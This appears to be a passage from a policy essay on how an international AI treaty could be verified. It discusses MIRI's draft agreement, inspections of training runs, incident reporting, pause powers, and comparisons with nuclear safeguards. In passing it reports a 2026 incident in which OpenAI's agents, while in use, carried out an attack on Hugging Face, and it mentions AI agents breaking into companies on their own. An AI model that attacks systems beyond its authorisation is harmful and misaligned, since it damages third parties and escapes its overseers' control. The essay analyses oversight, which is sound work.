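Getting armed forces to accept the checks would be much harder than drafting them. For any training run above 10^22 operations, MIRI's draft requires a government to show the agreement's technical staff all the training code and data, under supervision and with protection against copying. In a military laboratory, those data might include intercepted messages or the locations of spies. A government might also fear that an enemy would use a list of its military data centres to choose targets, as Iran has reason to fear about its uranium.

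Some checks would reveal less. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is working on. An air force might tolerate this, although the answers would still show how much computing power it had and when it used it.

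A realistic compromise might apply the same limits on training everywhere but let military testers check how military models behave. These testers would follow common standards and report serious accidents, so foreign inspectors would not have to see how an army uses its models. But outsiders would have to trust the army's tests, which a defence ministry racing a rival may be tempted to rush.

### Checking during training and use

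The IAEA's deadlines for detecting diversion, which run from a month to a year, reflect how long a government would need to make bomb parts.

Inspectors would have much less time to catch a violation in AI than in a nuclear program. A 100-day training run could start and finish between two annual checks. A finished model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes, and a thief could send it abroad in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Daley points out that if an agency discovers a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, the discovery gives it no warning.

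Inspectors would therefore need to start work before training begins. Under MIRI's draft, a developer must report in advance how many operations it plans to use. Inspectors check that the code contains only approved methods, and can ask for saved copies of the model during training. Belfield also wants testers to examine models at this stage, so that they can spot a dangerous ability before training is finished.

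Gaps in the monitoring record would matter as much as they do at a nuclear plant. If monitoring failed for a month, inspectors could still count the chips afterwards, but they might never find out what the chips had been used for.

Inspections would also have to continue after training ended. Customers often train a model further, and MIRI's draft would limit this to 10^23 operations for models that existed before the agreement. But as Daley notes, a "reasoning" model can gain new abilities without further training by using more computing power on each problem.

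The attack on Hugging Face happened entirely while OpenAI's agents were in use, so a perfect record of their training would not have stopped it. MIRI's draft mostly controls training, and its commentary concedes that controlling the use of models would require more invasive measures. The draft therefore leaves a serious gap in preventing accidents with existing models, although MIRI mainly aims to stop anyone from building a much more dangerous one.

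### Safety standards, incident reports and the power to stop a run

Nuclear safeguards protect a plant's operation from the inspectors. An AI safety inspector would need almost the opposite powers, including the power to interfere.

Inspection would first require a set of standards. Some could be simple, such as requiring an outsider to confirm that a test environment has no internet connection. It would be much harder to agree on standards for a model's conduct, such as how often it may ignore evidence that it is attacking a real company.

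The second is incident reporting. UN Today argues that a comprehensive treaty isn't realistic because AI is too hard to define and monitor, but that major powers could agree on risk thresholds and share incident reports. Krawec suggests that companies report incidents voluntarily. Voluntary reporting would be quicker to arrange, but it has limits. In the 2026 cases, Google confirmed its incidents after a newspaper had reported them.

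Existing arms control bodies can't demand such reports. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants around the world, published a report in March 2026 on how AI could help people design harmful chemicals. But Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes but AI Companies Are Not Answering* points out that the OPCW still cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests. The OPCW's treaty binds governments, so a new agreement would have to oblige governments to open their companies to inspectors.

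The American framework would put examiners inside AI companies permanently, and it compares them with the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear power station. An examiner who worked at OpenAI every day might have heard about the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But an examiner who works beside a company's staff for years may become too sympathetic to them, a danger bank regulators know well.

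The power to stop a run is the biggest departure from nuclear safeguards. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could order a pause if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A false alarm would be expensive, though the cost would be small compared with the harm the pause is meant to prevent. If each of the 29,000 chips in the earlier example cost $2.50 an hour to rent, a week's pause would cost about $12 million.

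Vetoes are a bigger problem. Either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse to let a run begin, but once it has begun, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so a government could veto a pause in its own training run. This makes the draft better at preventing a suspicious run from starting than at stopping one that turns out to be dangerous. The veto was probably hard to avoid, because neither country is likely to let an international official shut down its data centres. Even so, exempting pauses from the veto for the first 30 days would improve the draft. It already lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes to the training limits for that long, though these too are subject to the veto.

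### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

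Daley expects AI monitoring to meet the same difficulty in a worse form. The argument describes a loop:

1. A government fears what a rival could learn from monitoring, so it restricts what inspectors may see.
2. The rival is then less sure that nobody is cheating.
3. The agreement's opponents use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the original fear grows.

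An AI system that looks for hidden training runs can also analyse a laboratory's honest reports. Over time, those reports might show how often the laboratory runs experiments, how reliable the country's computers are, and how quickly it could expand its military computing. A rival could store the reports and analyse them again with a better model next year. A government that agrees to monitoring today therefore has to guess what future AI could learn from the records.

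How much checking is enough is partly a political question. In the test-ban debate, scientists knew that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity could muffle the shock. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Governments would argue similarly about what size of hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

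Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. Monitoring equipment should be "filterable", meaning that it should show whether a country is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what it recorded. The governments should also test possible methods of cheating together, under agreed assumptions, before anyone can use them to block a treaty. There is a precedent in nuclear testing, where an international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect tests, and negotiators later used its work in the 1996 treaty that banned them. AI changes too fast for anyone to wait that long. Daley also concedes that nobody knows whether filterable monitoring would work against a determined state.

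Daley's argument that better monitoring can make agreement harder is plausible, but monitoring doesn't always have that effect. Better spy satellites, for example, helped the superpowers agree on missile limits in the early 1970s. Satellites can also find large data centres and show roughly how much power they use. The argument is strongest when governments need to know what the chips are doing, which satellites can't show.

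Some safety checks carry less risk of revealing secrets to a rival. Confirming that a test machine has no internet connection, for example, reveals very little about how to build a better model. The details of a company's network could help a hacker, but the inspector wouldn't need to take them off site. Rivals might therefore agree on this kind of check before they agree on a limit to training.

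Daley also assumes that each country wants early warning of what the other is doing. A country that expects to win a lasting advantage by getting ahead has little reason to warn its rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. No inspection method can persuade a government to accept limits if it thinks it is about to win.

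### Is AI too general for a non-proliferation treaty?

In their essay for AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that a regime like the NPT would not suit AI, because AI is too general, cheap to adopt and easy to copy. Many advanced models are at least partly open source, so anyone can download and change them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone build a terrible weapon, but they argue that a physics degree might too, and that governments don't control degrees as they control weapons.

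*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), an article from the American think tank CNAS, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It accepts that the same general-purpose tools could advance science or help make weapons, but argues that nuclear governance already offers a template. Countries expanded the use of nuclear power while slowing the spread of bombs by controlling weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

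The nearest equivalent to those materials is advanced chips. Belfield argues that they may be easier to control, because many of the steps in making them involve only one to three companies each. By comparison, each dual-use product on the nuclear export-control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so the rules would not affect phones or washing machines.

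This answers part of the objection. Generality is a problem for a rule about how people use AI, because one model has too many uses to check, but much less of a problem for a rule about the size of a training run. The comparison with physics degrees also works only when AI is helping a person. An AI agent that breaks into a company on its own is more like a machine that nobody controls than like a graduate's knowledge.

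Copying is a harder problem. Chip controls can limit who trains a powerful new model, but inspectors and export officials cannot retrieve its weights once the developer has published them. A non-proliferation treaty for AI would therefore have to take effect before publication. Even then, efficiency gains would gradually let more people build a similar model themselves, so the treaty would allow time for other safety measures but would not keep a dangerous capability rare for decades.

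Critics also say that governments don't agree on the danger of AI, whereas they supposedly did agree on the danger of nuclear energy in 1957. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. The break-ins of 2026 supplied some, but the companies involved were mostly testing their own models. Governments that distrust those companies, or the country they come from, may want an independent agency to repeat the tests.

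### Where governments stood after the September meetings

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council at its meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. A week earlier, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) had argued that company leaders' own warnings demanded urgent work on international law. Five days after the meeting, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that AI arms control would fail without a way to check that commitments are kept, and that Australia could help to provide one.

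No AI inspection agency existed by early December, and no treaty gave international inspectors the right to enter an AI company. American opposition to centralised international control would be a serious obstacle to any of these designs, because American companies build many of the leading models and design most of the advanced chips.

The UN's structure is another obstacle. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no military mandate, so it can't design an inspection system that includes military data centres. The Security Council can discuss military AI, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

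An agreement that covered military computing would therefore probably have to start with those two countries. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examined what the two countries could and could not verify about each other's AI. They argue that verification could widen cooperation on cross-border risks by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its promises.
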